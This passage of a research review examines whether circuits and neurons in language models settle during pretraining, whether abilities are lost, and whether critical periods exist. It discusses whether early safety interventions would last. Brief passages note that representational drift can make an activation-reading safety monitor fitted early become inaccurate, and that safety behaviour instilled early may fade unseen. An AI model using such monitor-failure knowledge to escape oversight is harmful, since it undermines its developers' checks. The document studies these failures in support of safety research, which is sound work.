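The first error came from comparing checkpoints at unequal distances. Under the original rule, a construct counted as settled once at least 70% of its carrier neurons survived to a later checkpoint, and continued to do so. Near the end of training, only nearby checkpoints were left to compare, and fewer neurons drop out over a shorter distance. For one construct, measured from the same starting checkpoint, 61% of carriers survived to a checkpoint with 1.56 times as many tokens, and 72% to one with 1.25 times as many. This effect made twelve constructs appear to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens.

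The other error appeared in a short additional run with a decaying learning rate, which branched off at 1.57 trillion tokens and ended at 1.67 trillion. Its checkpoints were so close together that nearly every survival figure was above 70% from the start, so all 169 constructs appeared to settle at its first checkpoint. The corrected rule counts a construct as crossing the threshold only if it was below the threshold at one or more earlier checkpoints.

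Wilam made these corrections after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But the plan written in advance predicted that the carriers would settle, and the corrections removed the apparent evidence for this. The study's narrow scope is a more serious limitation, since it covers one training run of one model and uses artificial Python prompts.

### Neurons that persist

The best evidence for persistence comes from neurons shared by several models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. They called a neuron universal if the other models contained neurons that were active on much the same tokens. Its correlation with its best match had to be more than 0.5 higher than the best correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons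 together. Only 1 to 5% of neurons qualified.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for universal neurons in five copies of GPT-2 Small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training). Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The share was above 90% in the last two layers, 10 and 11, and lowest in the early middle layers. Ablating universal neurons also changed the model's predictions much more than ablating others, so disuse doesn't explain why they persist.

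This is good evidence that some neurons last, but we can't infer much from it about the typical neuron. If five independent runs all produce a neuron for the same thing, the data probably favour that neuron strongly, so it is likely to be unusually stable. The measure is also indirect. It counts a neuron as persisting if it still has a close match in other models, and Nandan and colleagues did not compare the neuron's activity at 100,000 steps with its activity at 300,000. They also did not estimate how much the label would change with a different sample of text.

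### Facts and mixture-of-experts models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, found much more turnover among neurons that help a model recall facts and associations. They used 906 examples, such as which city is a country's capital, and scored each neuron by how much its output raised the log-probability of the right answer. At every checkpoint of OLMo-7B they took the top 1% of neurons and compared successive lists:

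overlap = neurons on both lists / neurons on either list

The overlap peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000. At 4.9%, two lists of 100 neurons would share about nine. Yet ablating the current top 1% of neurons reduced accuracy by 96% on average, so the model depended heavily on neurons that would mostly no longer be in the top 1% at the next checkpoint.

Some of the decline from 10.2% to 4.9% may be an artefact of checkpoint spacing, because the checkpoints seem to be further apart after step 100,000 and, in Wilam's data, overlap falls as the gap between checkpoints grows. Wang and colleagues did not estimate noise either. A model may also still be learning facts late in training, so these results, unlike the agreement results, do not isolate change that happens while behaviour is stable.

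In the same study, OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, looked far more stable. Each layer's feed-forward block consists of 64 smaller blocks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. OLMoE's overlap rose to 44.2% by step 1.2 million, equivalent to two lists of 100 neurons sharing about 61. The distribution of importance across its layers also barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.97 between checkpoints, compared with 0.54 in OLMo-7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that the importance profile stabilises within 100,000 steps. The two models also differ in training data and depth, so the experts may not be the reason OLMoE was more stable.

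Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found OLMoE less settled when they compared checkpoints further apart. They ranked all the neurons in each layer's experts by the size of their contributions on a fixed set of texts. The median rank correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.939, but the average correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.337. In OpenMoE, another mixture-of-experts model, the corresponding figures were 0.842 and 0.450.

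OLMoE has 33 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. If the changes within each pair were independent, the correlation between the first and last checkpoints would be very roughly 0.939 to the power of 33, or 0.12. The actual correlation is 0.337, which suggests that some changes later reverse or that some neurons hardly change.

In OLMoE, whole experts appeared steadier than the neurons inside them. When Zhou and colleagues summed the importance of each expert's neurons, the median correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.990. They also picked out 240 cases in which the router's distribution of work shifted by at most 5% while the neuron correlation fell below 0.90, and 209 of these met both conditions again on separate texts. So the neurons can reorganise inside an expert while the router uses that expert about as much as before, and measuring only the experts would greatly understate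 how much the model had changed.

### How the results fit together

These studies seem to disagree about whether neurons persist, but each one follows a different set of neurons.

| Study | What the researchers followed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | The few dozen neurons behind half of the agreement effect, and the leading heads | Neurons mostly persisted after early shrinking; leading heads changed |
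| Wilam | The 7,373 neurons that respond most to a Python construct | Still changing at the end |
| Nandan and colleagues | The 5% or so of neurons with close matches in other models | Over 80% kept their matches |
| Wang and colleagues | The 1% of neurons that contribute most to recalling facts | Mostly replaced in OLMo-7B, more than half retained in OLMoE |
| Zhou and colleagues | The importance ranking of all neurons in the experts | Similar at neighbouring checkpoints, very different by the end |

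The agreement neurons in Pythia mostly stayed the same, while the carriers in OpenCoder didn't, which is the closest these findings come to a conflict. One possible explanation is size, since a core of 20 to 40 neurons could persist inside a population of thousands that keeps changing. When Wilam used stricter cut-offs, the carriers turned over at nearly the same relative rate, but even the smallest sets had 744 neurons. Another possible explanation is that Yao and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the prediction, while Wilam chose them by how strongly they respond. A neuron can respond strongly to a construct without contributing much to the prediction. Applying both methods to one model would show which difference matters.

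Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim. The heads that carry agreement changed after the behaviour was stable, and so did the large populations of neurons that carry Python constructs. The premise may be roughly true of small groups of especially influential neurons, apart from disruptions like the loss spikes.

Premise 3 could still be true even though premise 2 fails, since a structure that drifts can still resist retraining. If anything, a model that keeps performing a task while replacing the neurons involved seems to be under steady pressure to keep doing so.

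### Why the components keep changing

In animals, the neurons that represent a thing can also change over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) describes a similar drift in artificial networks whose weights keep moving long after their performance has converged.

The usual explanation is that many settings of the weights give the same loss, so noise in training can move the model from one to another. Suppose two neurons both respond to plural subjects, and one adds 3 to the model's score for "are" while the other adds 1. If the loss depends only on the total of 4, contributions of 2 and 2 or 0 and 4 would work equally well. Each gradient is noisy because it is computed from a small sample of text. If noise pushes the total up to 5, the loss rises and later steps correct it, but nothing corrects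 noise that only moves some of the contribution from one neuron to the other. Many such shifts can eventually exchange the neurons' roles.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed representational drift mathematically in a simple linear network. Noise built up into a random walk along directions that leave the loss unchanged, but caused only limited fluctuations along directions that raise it. They also predicted that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly.

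OpenCoder fits only part of this account. Wilam found that frequent constructs did not keep their carriers longer than rare ones did. The turnover in OpenCoder also kept slowing, whereas free diffusion at a constant learning rate should proceed at a constant speed.

The weights slowed down as well. With a common type of optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which for OpenCoder was 0.0003. If successive steps were independent, the distance would grow with the square root of their number, so 25,000 steps would move a typical weight by about

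0.0003 × √25,000 ≈ 0.047

In the one layer that Wilam measured, the distance the weights moved fell from about 65% of what independent steps would produce early in training to about 30% late in training. Over 25,000 steps, those distances would be about 0.031 and 0.014. Successive steps increasingly cancelled each other out, as if the weights were wandering inside a shrinking region.

Wilam favours the explanation that this region contains many equivalent implementations of the same function, and that gradient noise moves the model among them. In support of this, 57% of the neurons that left a construct's carrier set later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set at the same time. But the sets never reassembled. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the carrier set most similar to any checkpoint's was always that of a neighbouring checkpoint. The model seems to use a changing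 selection from a lasting pool of suitable neurons, rather than switch between a few fixed circuits.

Other causes have less support. New learning might push old carriers out, but Wilam found a correlation of only 0.09 between a construct's turnover and the growth of other constructs' sets. Neurons that served many constructs also turned over least, the opposite of what we would expect if constructs competed for neurons. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, could also contribute, but OpenCoder's developers did not publish their setting for it.

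Random movement alone does not obviously explain why the region becomes smaller, or why the agreement circuits in Pythia lost so many neurons. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) propose that drift is caused by implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. This could give drift a direction. If training favours solutions that use fewer neurons, circuits would shrink after the behaviour had stabilised. Yao and colleagues make a compatible suggestion, which they have not tested, that the early, diffuse circuit acts as a scaffold for a smaller and more specialised one.

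Drift of this kind leaves behaviour intact only while the rest of the network keeps adjusting to it. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* demonstrates this with a network whose hidden layers drift. Performance stayed good while training kept adjusting the output weights, but got worse when the researchers froze those weights. Stable behaviour can therefore depend on continued training, and a rule that training no longer rewards may disappear.

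An external detector does not get these adjustments. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports a simulation in which the weights of a simple network moved at random among equivalent solutions. The network's outputs did not change, but a decoder fitted to its initial activations quickly became inaccurate. The same could happen to a safety monitor that reads a language model's activations, so a developer who fits one at an early checkpoint should test it again at later ones.

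### When only the step size has shrunk

OpenCoder's carriers changed more slowly over time even at a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate cannot be the only reason that change slows. But most models are trained with a falling learning rate, which can account for some of the apparent settling.

The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that steps are independent. The distance the weights travel is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates. On a cosine schedule that falls to zero, the weights would travel about 90 times as far in the first tenth of the decay as in the last tenth. If the rate falls only to a tenth of its peak, the ratio would be about nine. Real steps are not independent, but turnover in the circuit would be low near the end of such a run even if nothing held the circuit in place.

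*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) notes that Pythia and OLMo 2 both used cosine learning rate schedules. Pythia's learning rate was still above 70% of its peak at step 50,000, so the decay cannot be the main reason that 20 of the 21 agreement neurons stayed in place between steps 18,000 and 50,000. But it could well be part of the reason that the circuits changed less in the second half of training. Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons were more persistent in the later interval, which a falling learning rate could also partly explain, if the rate was falling then.

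Turnover slowed for all 169 constructs during OpenCoder's short additional run, when the learning rate decayed. But the developers also changed the mix of training data at the same time, so Wilam could not attribute the slowing to the learning rate.

Other researchers have run into this problem when comparing checkpoints for different purposes. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of bilingual pretraining, used a constant learning rate because checkpoints at different points on a decaying schedule are not directly comparable. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes holding the rate constant during the main part of each run, then applying a separate decay when a finished model was needed. Checkpoints from the main part therefore come before any decay, whereas on a cosine schedule the rate would already have partly decayed.

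Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one, and tracking the components that carry the behaviour from when they form. Researchers could run a test with less compute by taking a late checkpoint of an existing model whose circuit seems to have settled, raising the learning rate to its earlier level, and continuing training on the same kind of data. If the components began to be replaced again, it would mean that the small training steps had been keeping them in place.

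## Abilities that form early and are then lost

Transience occurs when a model acquires an ability and then loses it within a single training run. It differs from turnover, in which a behaviour stays while its components change. Transience is a more serious problem for premise 2, because an ability that forms early may not survive.

### A pronoun rule that appears and disappears

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained models with 11.5 million parameters on web text for 4,400 steps, or about 288 million tokens. They tested the models on openings such as "Sue cried because", where the model should give "she" a higher probability than "he". In one run, accuracy reached 0.94 by step 925 but was near zero by step 3,500. Two more runs with different random seeds also learned the rule, but both ended with an accuracy of 0.17.

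The mix of training text stayed the same throughout, so the evidence for the rule was still arriving while the models lost it. Li and Sreedhar call this natural ungrokking. (Grokking is when a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.)

They also report that the loss curve shows no sign of the collapse, as we should expect. If pronouns of this kind made up one token in 10,000, and the loss on each rose by 2 nats, the average loss would rise by only 0.0002 nats. A developer would have to test for the rule to notice that the model had lost it.

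The main test contains only 12 pronoun items, so each item changes the score by about 8 percentage points. But the same rise and fall appeared on a second set of 864 items, which uses different sentence patterns and also covers other rules.

The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories in which "she" often follows a girl's name. It survived in none of the nine runs on web text, although one ended at 0.77, just below the threshold of 0.8. Varying the amount of distinct training text affected how far accuracy fell but not whether the rule survived. Li and Sreedhar conclude that whether a rule survives depends on how often the training text supports it. But the two corpora differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that.

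### Displacement and erasure

Li and Sreedhar tracked the competition between the two pronouns with a contrast margin. Like the gap G for subject-verb agreement, it is the average log ratio of two probabilities, here those of "she" and "he" after a girl's name. A positive margin means the model favours "she". With the full corpora, the final margin averaged +3.68 on TinyStories and −0.52 on web text. In the two web runs where the margin had risen high enough to be usable, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy, between steps 2,800 and 3,000. The learning rate began to fall only at step 3,080, so the schedule did not cause the collapse.

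The close timing is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it looks. Accuracy is how often "she" scores higher than "he", and the margin is the average difference between their scores, so the two should reverse at about the same time whatever the cause.

Li and Sreedhar distinguish two ways the rule could have disappeared. In erasure, the model can no longer handle the construction at all. In displacement, a competing pattern outweighs the rule, in this case the higher overall frequency of "he". They favour displacement because the models still completed "Tom cried because" correctly. However, a model that had lost everything it learned about names and always answered "he" would also complete that sentence correctly.

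Their later analyses suggest that little of the rule was left. They tried to read the name's gender from the activations at the position where the model predicts the pronoun. By the end of training, this worked 96% of the time on TinyStories but 56% on web text, where chance is 50%. In the TinyStories runs, one attention head in the last layer accounted for most of the margin, and the collapsed runs had no such head. Displacement may therefore explain why the model stopped following the rule, but these results suggest that the rule did not stay intact inside the model.

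It is also unclear how much of a rule the web models ever learned. Even while they were scoring well, the name's gender was readable only 50 to 64% of the time. A model that briefly favoured "she" after any name would also do well on "Sue cried because". The "Tom" items are meant to rule this out, but accuracy on them was still rising during the collapse, so some of the early success may have come from a temporary preference for "she".

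### Larger models

Li and Sreedhar ran the same test on public checkpoints of other models: five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and OLMo-1B. All of them learned the rule early. The smallest Pythia model then declined the most, and the Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more did not collapse. In the models that did collapse, accuracy on the "Tom" items stayed at or near its maximum throughout, so a general preference for "she" cannot explain their early success.

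One possible explanation is that small models lack the capacity to keep a rare rule alongside a common default, while larger models can keep both. But small Pythia models also decline in other ways. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports that loss rises late in training in models of up to 410 million parameters. Pythia-160M's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last.

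Godey and his co-authors trace this to the final layer, which has to produce probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens from a list of fewer than about 1,000 numbers. They suspect that token frequency comes to dominate that layer's output. This would favour "he" over "she", so the loss of the pronoun rule could be one symptom of a general decline that does appear in the loss curve. But the 410-million-parameter model also declined and kept the rule, so the match is imperfect. Checking whether the pronoun rule or general performance starts to decline first in the two smallest models would help to separate the explanations.

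Large models also lose abilities during training. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested Pythia models on 12 tasks and found that the largest, with 12 billion parameters, got worse on up to eight of them as training went on. On five of the eight, larger models lost more. One of these five tasks is to complete a famous quotation with a different last word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Here too, a specific cue competes with a frequent pattern, and a larger model may do worse because it has learned the quotation better. Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to struggle, so their results don't show how common such losses are.

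*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports similar results for Anthropic's models over 400 billion tokens of training. Performance on many tasks rose and then fell, especially in the larger models.

Another ability disappears in a model with well over 410 million parameters. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model can tell from position alone that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective in "the gluck is wug". They replaced the words' learned representations with random vectors, then used a classifier to read the part of speech from the model's activations. In BERT models, which learn by filling in missing words, the classifier's accuracy rose early in training but fell to chance by the end. Anand and colleagues found that the ability was also temporary in Pythia-1.4B. They attribute the loss to models coming to rely on what they have stored about each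 word instead of working out its part of speech from context.

For premise 2, this means that an ability can form without settling, even when we look only at behaviour. It also complicates the argument for acting early. A safety behaviour that a developer instils in the first few per cent of pretraining could be gone by the end without any sign in the loss curve, so a test at an early checkpoint can't replace one on the finished model.

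### Early structures that end up with a different role

Sometimes a structure disappears without the model losing an ability. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found 229 neurons in Pythia-70M that accurately distinguished German from English text at some point in training. Most gained this selectivity around checkpoint 10 and had lost it by checkpoint 15. Ablating them mostly had no noticeable effect, so the model apparently made little use of them as German detectors before repurposing them.

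A few of the detectors kept their role, and one became important. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by over 10% at checkpoint 100, as later neurons began to depend on it to complete common German phrases. At checkpoint 10, a researcher would have found many accurate detectors but no easy way to tell which would matter.

The lost structure can also be harmful. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin explain why Pythia models at first give the wrong name in the John-and-Mary sentence. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave the right name only 31.7% of the time. A group of attention heads was already copying the repeated name to the output, while the head that later suppresses that name directed less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. By step 3,000, that share had risen to 85%, and performance was recovering.

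They then inserted the suppressing head's final weights into the model at step 2,000 and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose to 68.7%. The early copying was therefore only half of a mechanism, and its effect on the model's answers depended on a part that had not yet formed. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine additional runs they checked. As with the pronoun rule, the loss curve did not show the problem, since loss on general text kept falling throughout.

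### Destroying a rule and restoring it

Li and Sreedhar tested the effect of supporting evidence directly by editing the training text. For a second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", they changed a share of the correct uses of "an" in TinyStories to "a", which turned each supporting example into a counter-example. If S is the original number of supporting examples, C the number of counter-examples and p the share changed, the new ratio is

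support ratio = (1 − p)S / (C + pS)

TinyStories has 485,862 supporting examples and 20,731 counter-examples. Changing half of the supporting examples into counter-examples therefore lowers the ratio from 23.4 to 0.92. Li and Sreedhar trained three models at each dose.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Support ratio | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
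| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

The models' handling of pronoun gender, negation and irregular past tenses hardly changed. Every model trained on the same stories apart from these edits, so this is much better evidence for the role of support than the comparison between corpora. Changing "she" to "he" after girls' names had a similar effect, lowering the final pronoun margin from +3.68 to −2.99 at the full dose.

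All these models trained on the edited text from the first step, so the experiment does not test whether a settled rule can be removed. At the full dose, the "an" rule never appeared, so "destroying" a rule here includes preventing it from forming.

In the reverse experiment, Li and Sreedhar added passages to the web text in which "she" follows girls' names and "he" follows boys' names, and removed an equal amount of neutral text. The added support for this rule ranged from a hundredth of that found in TinyStories to three times as much. None of the 12 models kept the rule and passed the controls. One scored 0.92 on the girls' names but failed the control on boys' names, so it may only have learned to say "she" more often.

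At the dose that matched TinyStories, the average margin rose to +0.16, and a last-layer head became about twice as important as in the untreated models. So the added text changed the mechanism, but not enough to restore the behaviour. At three times that dose, the margin was negative again.

These doses were spread over the whole run, so Li and Sreedhar also tried concentrating the matched dose in one part of it:

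- **Steps 0 to 2,400, before the collapse.** The three models ended at 0.17, 0.36 and 0.66. One had reached 1.00 during the dose and lost the rule after it ended, but untreated models also learned the rule and lost it later.
- **Steps 2,800 to 4,400, after the collapse had begun.** None of the three models recovered.

The late dose is the most direct evidence here for premise 3. Its roughly 480,000 supporting examples did not bring back a rule that the model had recently followed. However, the default that persisted despite the new data had replaced an early rule that the model lost easily.

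These results do not establish that later data cannot restore a rule. The edits that destroyed the pronoun rule changed the evidence about the names used in the test. The added passages used other names, to prevent the models from memorising the answers, and left the evidence about the tested names unchanged. To recover, a model had to generalise from the new names to the tested ones. The learning rate was also falling for 1,320 of the 1,600 steps in the late window, which would have weakened the effect of any data.

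Li and Sreedhar recorded 42 predictions before looking at the relevant results. Of these, 22 were correct, 12 were wrong and 8 could not be scored. They had expected the matched dose to restore the rule, but it did not. Their theory of how much support a rule needs to survive also failed its two main tests, so the direction of the effect is much better established than the threshold.

A smaller experiment suggests why suitable data may not bring an ability back. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer transformer two labelled handwritten characters and a third to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The model could copy the label of the matching example, or it could remember the class's label and pick it out of the two shown. It mostly copied early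 in training, but later relied on remembering instead.

Singh and colleagues then trained a model on sequences that only the memory strategy could solve, before switching to sequences that either memory or copying could solve. Copying appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched late. A plausible reason is that the model was already answering correctly from memory, so the new data put little pressure on it to learn anything else. If so, training on data that requires a lost ability may restore it even when data that merely permits it does not.

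The choice of training data can also keep the ability from fading. Copying persisted when one of the labelled examples was identical to the character the model had to label. Anand and colleagues got a related result by repeatedly resetting the model's word representations during training, so that it could not rely on what it had stored about each word. This preserved its ability to handle unfamiliar words in a small artificial task. A fine-tuning version of the method also gave an already trained GPT-2 model this ability on a simple logic task.

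Restoring old weights is another option. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* that the first layers of image classifiers cope best with noise and blur early in training. When they returned those layers to an earlier checkpoint and continued training with a low learning rate for them, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 43.1%.

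Li and Sreedhar ran a more limited test on the pronoun rule, swapping the outputs of single components between each web model's best and final checkpoints. No component from the best checkpoint recovered more than 38% of the lost margin when placed in the final one. In the other direction, one component from the final checkpoint was enough to cause between 52% and 163% of the collapse. They did not test whether restoring several layers together and then continuing training, as Yang and colleagues did, would bring the rule back.

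## Critical periods and the lasting effect of data order

The fact that a structure settles early doesn't mean that early data matters most. A critical period is a stretch of training in which data has a lasting effect that the same data would not have later. Researchers can find one without examining any circuits, by giving otherwise identical models the same data, or the same defect in the data, at different times and comparing the finished models.

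Suppose two models train on the same novels and computer code, but one starts with the novels and the other with the code. If the models end up alike, there was no critical period for either kind of text, even if every circuit settled within the first few per cent of training. A difference between them could be due to a critical period, even if both models were still replacing neurons at the last step.

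The two models could also differ simply because each has partly forgotten what it read first. A fair test therefore ends with the same long stretch of training for both models, at a learning rate high enough to change them. If the early data still has an effect after that, this is a reason to act early that does not depend on premise 2.

### Blurred images

The idea of a critical period comes from biology. Children with cataracts can keep poor sight in the affected eye even after surgery, and the outcome is worse when the defect starts earlier or lasts longer. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated this defect in an image classifier. They shrank 32 × 32 pixel photographs to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained the network on these blurred photographs for some number of epochs (passes through the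 data) and then on sharp ones for 160 more, the same number they used for a network trained only on sharp photographs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the finished network was much worse, with up to three times the error.

They then blurred the photographs for only 40 epochs, starting at different points. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. Blur that began much later did little or no harm.

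The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, to 16% of its starting value by epoch 60, and this decay alone could make early images more influential. But the same pattern appeared at a constant learning rate, though over a longer period. It also appeared in other architectures and with another optimiser. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found critical periods in networks that compute only linear functions.

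Networks that began training on upside-down photographs or shuffled labels, by contrast, recovered fully. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that a network learns from blurred photographs that images have no fine detail, but learns nothing from noise. So a network does not have a single critical period for all kinds of data, and researchers have to test each kind. We can't assume that early exposure to hazardous text has a lasting effect just because early exposure to blur does.

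Achille and colleagues link the critical period to the Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions would change if its weights changed slightly. They tracked its trace:

tr F = average of ‖∇ log p(label)‖²

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the label is a random draw from the network's own predictions. The trace rose steeply at first and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving slightly. The network was most vulnerable to blur when the trace was high.

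Blur also changed how information was distributed across layers. Normally most of it was in the middle layers, but after 100 epochs of blur most was in the top layers, and it stayed there once the images were sharp. When the blur ended sooner, the network could still shift the information back to the middle. On this view, the critical period closes when the network can no longer redistribute information among its layers. The evidence is mainly that the curves coincide, which doesn't establish the cause. The measure is also a total for each layer, so it could stay constant while neurons within the layer swapped functions.

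### Second languages

People who start a second language late usually learn it less well, and adults who stop using their first language seldom forget it entirely. Some researchers attribute this to the maturing brain, and others to learning itself, which they think makes any successful learner less flexible. If the second group is right, language models should show both effects.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) found neither critical period effect in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, and RoBERTa, a model of similar size that fills in missing words. Training made six passes over 600 million tokens of English and as many of German or Finnish. Some models alternated between the two languages from the start, while others finished one before beginning the other.

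Models that started training on English late ended up about as good at it as models trained on it from the start, or better. Models trained on English first lost almost all of their ability in it after the switch to another language. In a further experiment with a single run per condition, training on the first language for 48 passes instead of six did not protect it from this loss.

To produce the human pattern, Constantinescu and colleagues had to reduce the model's flexibility on purpose. After the first language, they trained on

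loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty

where the penalty grows as the model moves weights that matter for the first language. (It uses the Fisher information to decide which weights those are.) With a moderate λ, the model kept much of its first language and learned the second less well. Keeping the first language at full strength cost about 1.5 nats of loss on the second, which is a very large cost.

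The comparison favours the late starters in one respect, because they could forget their first language while the alternating models had to retain both. When late starters continued training on their first language alongside English, GPT-2 learned English less well than when it trained on English alone, but RoBERTa learned it better. The late starters also began English with a fresh optimiser, which a model partway through an ordinary pretraining run does not get.

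Speech models give a similar result. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained models on child-directed speech and tested whether they could tell speech sounds apart. Models that started a second language later tended to do better on it, and longer exposure to their first language did not prevent them from forgetting it.

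The analogy with children holds up better in one case. People adopted abroad as young children can lose their first language and still show lasting effects of having heard it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models also keep traces of a forgotten first language, although nothing in their training reduces their flexibility with age. This suggests that the order of experience can have lasting effects without a biological critical period. It doesn't suggest that the first language resists replacement, because the models, like the adoptees, had lost the language except for traces that researchers had to look for.

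The text experiments are evidence against premise 3 of the safety argument, because later data displaced the first language even though the models had learned it thoroughly. But the models were small, and they were trained on as much later data as earlier data. Fine-tuning usually involves far less.

### Ordinary pretraining text

Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that learning made networks inflexible in earlier studies because those networks were so small. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) found support for this in image classifiers. They trained networks of different widths on randomly labelled images for 30,000 steps, then mostly on correctly labelled ones for 120,000. The narrow networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size trained with correct labels from the start. The starting data made almost no difference to the accuracy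 of the widest networks.

The narrow networks had also mostly forgotten the random labels, so early data can do lasting harm even after a model forgets it. Harwani and Zheng found that narrow networks reused more of the hidden units that had been most active on the early data. They suggest that such units are hard to repurpose once a network has lost plasticity.

The next experiment used language models of three sizes, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, some models trained on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model trained on a mixture with 75% English. The models that started on other data finished with a higher loss on English than those that started on English, at all three sizes and at a constant learning rate.

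A simpler explanation than a critical period is that the English-first models became better at English because they were trained on more of it. English made up 87.5% of their training, compared with 37.5% for the other models. Harwani and Zheng consider the second half of training largely sufficient for the effect of this difference to disappear. I doubt it, because the largest model was trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes in total, or 1.4 bytes per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

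Their remedy has the same problem. Replacing 30% of the training steps with steps on English text throughout the run reduced the gap but also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%. To separate timing from quantity, they would need to move the same English text from late in the run to early, without adding any.

Another way to study timing is to ask which texts push a model towards its final state at each stage of an existing run. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, did this for 18 configurations of Pythia and PolyPythias. They treat the weights as a point in space and define the contribution of a training step as

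contribution = (distance to final weights before the step)² − (distance after it)²

If a step brings the weights from 5 units away to 4, it contributes 25 − 16 = 9. They divided each step's contribution among the texts in the batch, using the published checkpoints to approximate the steps in between.

Texts about science and computing were common among those that contributed least in the first half of training, and later became more prominent among those that contributed most. Literary texts showed the opposite trend. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, contributions were largest around step 40,000. Until about step 70,000, at most about 1% of texts pushed the weights away from their final values, but 8 to 10% did near the end of training.

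The results partly fit the common practice of saving mathematics and code for late in pretraining, but they are not evidence for a critical period. Pythia's developers did not vary the order of subjects, so nobody knows what would have happened if the literature had come last. The score also depends on where the run ended. When Nishida and colleagues instead measured distance to a much earlier checkpoint, the ranking of texts changed markedly. When they scored texts by their effect on the loss for particular subjects, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear.

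### Formal languages before ordinary text

Better evidence that timing matters comes from briefly training models, before ordinary pretraining, on sequences generated by a simple program, which seem unlikely to help with English. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), an early example, used formal languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, with such data making up 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. These models reached the same loss as models trained without it, using 55% as much natural-language text, 67% as much code or 86% as much informal mathematics.

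In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested whether this data has to come first. Each of their sequences adds symbols to the top of a stack or removes the top one, and the model has to list what the stack contains. For example, after "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack contains A and C. They inserted the same phase of training on these sequences before language pretraining, after 25, 50 or 75% of it, or at the end. They then fine-tuned each model on questions that require several steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace.

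The gain was largest when the stack task came first, smaller when it came partway through, and absent when it came at the end. In the main experiments, with the task first, the biggest improvement was 3.9 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the right answer. Loss on ordinary text was about the same or slightly worse with the stack task than without it.

This fits the definition of a critical period better than any other evidence here from models trained on natural language, because the researchers moved the same data to different points in pretraining and kept the amount of ordinary text constant. The result for data placed at the end is the least informative, since the stack task may simply have disrupted the model's knowledge of language just before the test.

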